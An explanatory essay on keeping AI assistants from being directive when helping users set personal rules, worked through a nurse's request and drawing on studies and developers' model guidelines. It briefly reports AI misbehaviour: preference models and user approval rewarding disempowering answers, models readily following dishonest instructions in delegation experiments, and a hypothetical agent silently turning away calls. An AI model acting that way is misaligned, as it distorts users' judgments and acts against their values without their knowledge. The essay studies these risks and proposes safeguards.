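An assistant could also reveal its leanings before it drafts anything. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* tested something similar with 149 people in India and the US, who wrote short essays while GPT-4o suggested text. Some first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions on topics such as family, trust and religion. The AI's suggestions made up 24% of the finished essay for people who saw the chart at the start, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart.

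The researchers report an average reduction of 20% across three versions of the chart, but only that version had a statistically significant effect. The other two groups answered the questions themselves before seeing the chart, and one of them saw its own answers beside the AI's, which should have been the most informative comparison. The essays were also about subjects like favourite foods, and using less of an AI's text doesn't make an essay truer to its author. Still, an assistant could easily tell the nurse that it tends to recommend boundaries to people who complain about demands on them.

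### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking over reliance on it. One reason given is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them could affect society more than one person doing the same. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code she doesn't want to learn to write. It also tells Claude to be honest when the truth is unwelcome, and to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they choose something legal that endangers only themselves.

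The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Under the spec, the assistant should also avoid flattery, act as a firm sounding board, and support people's ties to the wider world rather than encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said it would soon introduce this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions.

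None of these passages mentions a request for standing rules. The nurse's request could affect more of her life than one question about a relationship, though it doesn't look high-stakes, since each rule sounds mild and she isn't about to leave anyone. An assistant following the constitution should ask whether she would endorse relying on the list if she knew how the assistant had produced it. An assistant following the Model Spec should worry about which parts of her life it left out. Both documents seem to favour drafting the rules with her over refusing or producing all ten at once, but that is an inference from general principles.

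### Answers people like and answers that help them think

Written principles don't guarantee how a model will behave, so Cheng and colleagues tested ways to make models less directive. They counted an answer as directive if it supplied the interpretation, decision or script for the user. Telling someone to do a PhD counted, even if good evidence supported the advice, but giving them facts about PhD programmes or encouraging them to reflect did not.

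One remedy was to add a note about the user's goal to the prompt. In tests on three commercial models and four small open ones, directive answers became less common with a note that the user wanted to figure the matter out herself, and more common with a note that she wanted a fast answer. A general instruction to think about users' long-term goals wasn't enough.

When the models had to choose the user's goal themselves, the commercial models chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, and the open models at most 8%. The commercial models may have been right, since many of these users had asked outright for a verdict. But if an assistant guesses that the nurse wants something quick, she gets ten rules and never learns that it could have helped her another way.

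The other remedy was to retrain the four open models on pairs of answers so that they preferred the less directive one. This worked about as well as the notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred answers and was also the main judge of the results, so the retrained models may partly have learned to produce the kind of answer Gemini rates highly. But two human annotators agreed with its labels fairly well.

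The less directive models scored lower on an automated measure of quality. Two hundred human raters also preferred the original, directive answers at first. But when asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one. Nobody has tested whether people given less directive answers make decisions they are happier with.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. Users' approval was above average for conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. It was below average for conversations with signs that someone's value judgments had actually become distorted, but by then the earlier approval may already have produced a training signal. The researchers also examined a preference model, which scores answers during training. Although its developers had built it to reward helpful, honest and harmless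 behaviour, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

A developer that trains its models on immediate approval would therefore tend to get assistants that write the ten rules. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people may want to defer. But of the 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues, only six leaned towards being told what to do.

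Limiting what an assistant remembers would solve only part of the problem. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships, including topics such as setting boundaries, on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third's had neither. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent, and said they would take a larger share of its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these changes.

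Memory may still affect how readily people accept a chatbot's suggestions. In a task at the end of the study, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions than people with the plain chatbot did, but no more of its impossible ones. This was an exploratory result from many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. After the five days, people in both groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which is a good reason for an assistant to suggest that the nurse talk to someone who knows her.

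### The nurse's request, worked through

Suppose the nurse asks again for ten rules, and this time the assistant offers either to write a quick list for her to react to or to spend twenty minutes helping her write rules she might keep. She picks the second. Offering both answers the charge of paternalism, because she makes the choice. Nobody has tested this approach, though results from Cheng and colleagues show that models answer quite differently when told which kind of help the user wants.

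The assistant asks her to recall an evening when she was sorry she had answered the phone and one when she was glad. She remembers redoing the rota until eleven while her dinner went cold. She also remembers an hour on the phone with a colleague whose mother had just died, which she has never regretted. Her months of complaints about work would not have included that call. This step has the best support, since Klingefjord's interviews used past choices, and researchers drew out what neonatal nurses knew by asking about specific incidents.

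Before showing her any wording, the assistant asks her to write a sentence herself. She types, "I don't want them to just assume I'm free." It then offers three versions that keep her phrase about assuming but would lead her to act differently:

- No work requests after six.
- No rota work after six.
- After six, people can ask, but I don't have to say yes.

Chi's experiment gives some reason to have the nurse write first. So does the finding by Röttger and colleagues that an AI distorted people's views about half as much when it revised their full paragraphs. Nobody has tested whether showing alternatives helps people reject a bad draft, but it is a sensible guess, because the writers studied by Bhat and colleagues accepted suggestions that "weren't wrong", and the nurse can't accept all three of these at once. Borrowing her phrasing carries some risk, since people in the study by Yun and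 colleagues often judged a portrait by whether it sounded like them.

The assistant next presents three hard cases: a colleague rings at seven in tears, the manager rings at twenty to six wanting the rota by morning, and the manager rings at eight calling a staffing gap an emergency. The nurse says what she would want to do in each case before the assistant points out what each version would require. The first version fails in the colleague's case, and none of the three covers the call at twenty to six. Trials of medical values clarification indirectly support this method, because the exercises that worked best compared people's options with what they had said mattered to them. But those exercises concerned one decision with known options, so applying the method to general rules is still a proposal.

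The assistant then writes down the rule's purpose, its exceptions and whatever she is still unsure about:

An assistant can help the user record each rule with its reason, exceptions, open questions and a review date, and note that an AI helped write it. For example, an entry might read, "I don't do rota work after six, or before six if it would take up my evening, because I don't want them to just assume I'm free. This doesn't apply to colleagues who need to talk. I'm not sure what to do if the same person calls every week. I wrote this in March with an AI's help, and I'll look at it again on 1 June."

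Recording the doubt is also a proposal, but it addresses a known problem. AI rewriting made the least confident writers sound much surer than they had in their own words. The rule also keeps a fairly sharp boundary, which helps with self-control. If these evenings support only three rules, the assistant should write three, even though she asked for ten.

At the review in June, an arbitrary date, the assistant could ask which calls she declined and whether she knows what the callers wanted. It should not begin by asking whether she kept the rule, because she could have kept it perfectly and still let someone down. It could also suggest that she ask a colleague how the rule has worked for the ward. The flight simulator experiments give this kind of question some support, since people made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy.

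Finally, suppose that in May she asks the assistant whether to return a missed call. With the list in its memory, it could reply that she values her evenings. She would hear the assistant's own words from March as a fact about herself. Lang warns that a belief implanted this way can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The assistant should first ask what she thinks. If it then mentions the rule, it should include the date, the exceptions and the doubt. No experiment has compared these two ways of using a saved list, although both would be easy to build.

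All this takes much longer than a minute, and many people will want a quick version. The assistant can still write one, marking which rules are guesses and leaving out any it has no evidence for.

### Agents that act on a saved list

An agent is an assistant that can act for its user, for example by answering messages. If the nurse gives one access to her phone and it treats "no work requests after six" as an instruction, it will apply the rule to every call, without the exceptions a tired or curious person might make. Suppose she gets twenty evening calls a month, and one is from someone in trouble. The agent would turn away twelve such calls in a year.

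When she applied the rule herself, she heard the phone ring and might have felt uneasy enough to call back. If an agent applies it, she may never learn that anyone called. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment to include actions taken on a person's behalf that don't fit her values, so she could be disempowered twelve times a year without knowing it. The agent is also less likely than a human assistant to object, judging by how readily models followed dishonest instructions in the delegation experiments.

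No study here tested safeguards for this situation, so this is a proposal. An agent shouldn't treat a statement of values as permission to act. The nurse should approve a separate and narrower set of instructions, such as "after six, tell my manager I'll reply about the rota tomorrow". When the agent can't tell what a caller wants, it should put the call through, because an unnecessary interruption takes a minute of her time and a missed crisis could do someone else far more harm. It should prefer steps she can undo, such as holding a message rather than refusing it. It should also show her what it turned away, in the callers' own words.

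The agent could also ask her before every action, but she would soon approve its requests without reading them. It would do better to ask only about cases unlike any she has already decided, and to stop using any instruction past its review date.

### Users in crisis, young users and people with too many choices

A twenty-minute interview about values is a bad idea for someone in crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. If the nurse hasn't slept properly for a week, the assistant could help her get through tonight by drafting a message that asks someone else to take ward calls, and leave questions about her values until later. If she may be in danger, it should help her reach emergency services or someone she trusts before discussing rules.

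Sharma and colleagues also describe users who gave Claude titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions. An assistant that writes rules for such a person to live by reinforces this deference, even if every rule is sensible. It could still help with practical tasks while declining to be the one who grants permission.

An assistant has even less reason to treat a list of values as settled when the user is a teenager. Nearly 20% of adolescents turn to chatbots for personal guidance, according to Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026). OpenAI's Model Spec has separate principles for users under 18, under which the model should put their safety first and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. If a fifteen-year-old asks who she is, the assistant could give her questions to discuss with a friend or an aunt,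 and some values to try out for a month. Saving "you are an introvert who values independence" and repeating it for three years could harm her more than the nurse, because she has less past experience to compare it with.

People who feel overwhelmed by choice are the hardest to help, because questions and alternatives both add to the overwhelm. One person who donated chats to Cheng and colleagues blamed "decision overwhelm" for wanting to hand choices to ChatGPT. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes Hailey, a patient who struggled to tolerate uncertainty and asked ChatGPT what messages from men she was dating meant, whether a graduate school should have replied by now and whether her ex-boyfriend would come back. A Socratic assistant might have kept her analysing the men's messages all night, and a directive one, by telling her what a message meant,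 would have given her a reason to return with the next.

Such a person may do better with a small, temporary rule, such as "this week, I don't reply to messages after ten." It gives her some relief without describing who she is, and after a week she will have some experience to judge it by. This is also a proposal, and its weakness is that she may come back every Sunday for another rule. If she does, the assistant should point this out and suggest that she choose the next one with someone who knows her.
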